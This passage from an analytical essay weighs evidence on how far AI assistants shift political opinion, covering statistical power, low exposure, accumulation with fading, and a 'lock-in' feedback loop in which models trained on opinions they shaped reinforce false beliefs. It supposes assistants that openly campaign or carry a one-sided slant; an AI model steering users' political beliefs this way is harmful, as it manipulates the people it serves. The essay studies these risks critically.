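where $\delta$ is the effect in SD and $R^2$ is the share of the variation in final answers that earlier answers explain. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning that the study would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five.

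To detect an effect of 0.03 SD without using participants' earlier answers, researchers need 2 × 2.8² / 0.03² ≈ 17,400 people per group. If earlier answers explain 80% of the variation, researchers need only a fifth as many, about 3,500. The 80% figure is realistic for a stable opinion measured several times in advance, and the margin of error in Velez's experiment, which used six earlier measurements, implies roughly the same figure. Even so, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.045 SD or more, which is larger than the effect it found.

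Recruitment is a serious obstacle. Velez and colleagues sent 4.97 million invitations, and 2,566 people completed the final survey. At that rate, recruiting two groups of 3,500 would take about 13.6 million invitations, which is more than all the registered voters with an email address on file in the three states they recruited from. Without participants' earlier answers, it would take about 68 million.

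Low exposure makes the effect much harder to detect. If an answer moves the people who see it by 0.10 SD but only 15% of a group see it, the group's average moves by 0.015 SD. Detecting that takes about 14,000 people per group, even with good earlier survey answers from participants. If researchers instead assigned people at random when they asked the relevant question, everyone in the study would be exposed, and about 310 people per group would be enough. This design would measure the effect only on people who ask, so researchers would still need usage records to learn how many do.

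Small studies can also overestimate effects. Coppock and colleagues ran each of their weekly experiments on 1,000 or 2,000 people, and in one, an ad appeared to raise favourability by more than half a point, ten times the average effect across all the experiments. They warn that if journals had published only the significant results, readers would have seen a few large effects in opposite directions and tried to explain differences that were mostly due to chance.

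### Small shifts that add up

Those who fear assistants' influence can accept that one month's effect is small and argue that it accumulates. How far it does depends on fading. If assistants produce a fresh shift $s$ every month and a share $r$ of the total survives to the next month, the total approaches

$$\frac{s}{1-r}$$

In the high case, each month adds a new shift of 0.053 SD. If 40% of the accumulated shift survives from one month to the next, the total levels off at 0.053 / 0.6 ≈ 0.088 SD, or about 3.5 percentage points. That would decide many elections, but it requires assistants to campaign openly to 15% of adults each month for years without becoming less persuasive. With the low case's exposure and effect, and the same fading, the total levels off at about 0.003 SD, or just over a tenth of a percentage point.

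The worry becomes more serious if models are also trained on opinions they have shaped. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop that could lock a whole population into a false belief. Suppose a tenant tells an assistant that rent caps lower rents everywhere. Developers train the next model on conversations like hers, and it repeats the claim to her. She takes this as independent confirmation and becomes more confident, although the model's answer partly reflects her own opinion.

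In their mathematical model, one AI exchanges beliefs with $N-1$ people who do not talk to one another. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of $\lambda_2$, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. Beliefs settle on the truth if

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2\leq 1$$

and on something false if the product is greater than 1. With 100 people, weights of 0.1 in each direction are exactly at the threshold, so even modest trust can cause lock-in. Larger populations need less trust per person, though Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows.

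A simulation of the loop used 100 copies of a language model, each playing a person who repeatedly consulted an authority that had read everyone's beliefs. On all four topics, the group converged near one extreme. This shows that the process can occur in natural language, but language models told to trust an authority may change their beliefs very differently from people.

Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real use comes from 837,989 conversations on a site that gave people access to ChatGPT's models. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages were. The trend in variety turned downward after all three model updates they could test, but over the whole year variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures suggested a decline after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically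 significant. They call the evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops occur. Less varied messages also do not show that users' opinions have converged, since people may have started using the models for different tasks.

The estimates above suggest a weak feedback loop. Suppose a one-sided assistant starts with a slant equivalent to 1 SD of public opinion and moves the population by 0.021 SD, as in the high case. If the next model copied that entire shift, its slant would grow by only about 2%, and the extra slant would move people by another 0.0004 SD. For the shift to grow without limit, each round would have to add at least as much as the last. Qiu's model can produce this growth because it includes neither fading beliefs nor forces such as fact-checking.

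However, the experiments behind this estimate lasted weeks, and lock-in could take decades. People may also come to trust assistants more and consult other sources less, which would raise several of the estimate's inputs together. Personalization would not remove the risk either. Qiu and colleagues argue that it only replaces one echo chamber shared by all users with a smaller one for each user. The forum essay *Risks from AI persuasion* warns that training on customers' feedback could produce systems that reinforce what people already believe. Population averages would mostly miss this lock-in of individual users.

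### The case for calm

Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that persuasiveness is the "easy" part, and that it is harder to get someone's attention and then change a view they already hold. He cites an estimate from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) that chatbots cost $48–75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Even a very persuasive chatbot is therefore only moderately cheaper once the cost of reaching people is included.

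The estimate supports Simon's view that exposure matters, since exposure is low and is the largest source of uncertainty. But his argument fits campaigns better than popular assistants, because a campaign has to buy attention, while the company behind an assistant already has it whenever a user asks a political question.

Others argue from the lack of visible effects. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that AI's persuasive power in studies carries over to the real world. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) gives such real-world impressions more weight than the experiments, and places current AI's persuasiveness somewhere between that of an average person and an average professional persuader.

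This is a strong argument against very large effects, which would be hard to miss, but a weak one against effects the size of the high case. In the towns DellaVigna and Kaplan studied, the vote moved by 3.5 points between 1996 and 2000. They could isolate Fox News's much smaller contribution only because the channel reached some towns before others. ChatGPT became available across the country at once, so an effect of 0.8 points could go unnoticed in election results.

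AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, also judges that concerns about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated". This judgment is mainly about political knowledge. AISI finds little sign that chatbots are making people less well informed, but voters could stay just as well informed and still move toward one side.
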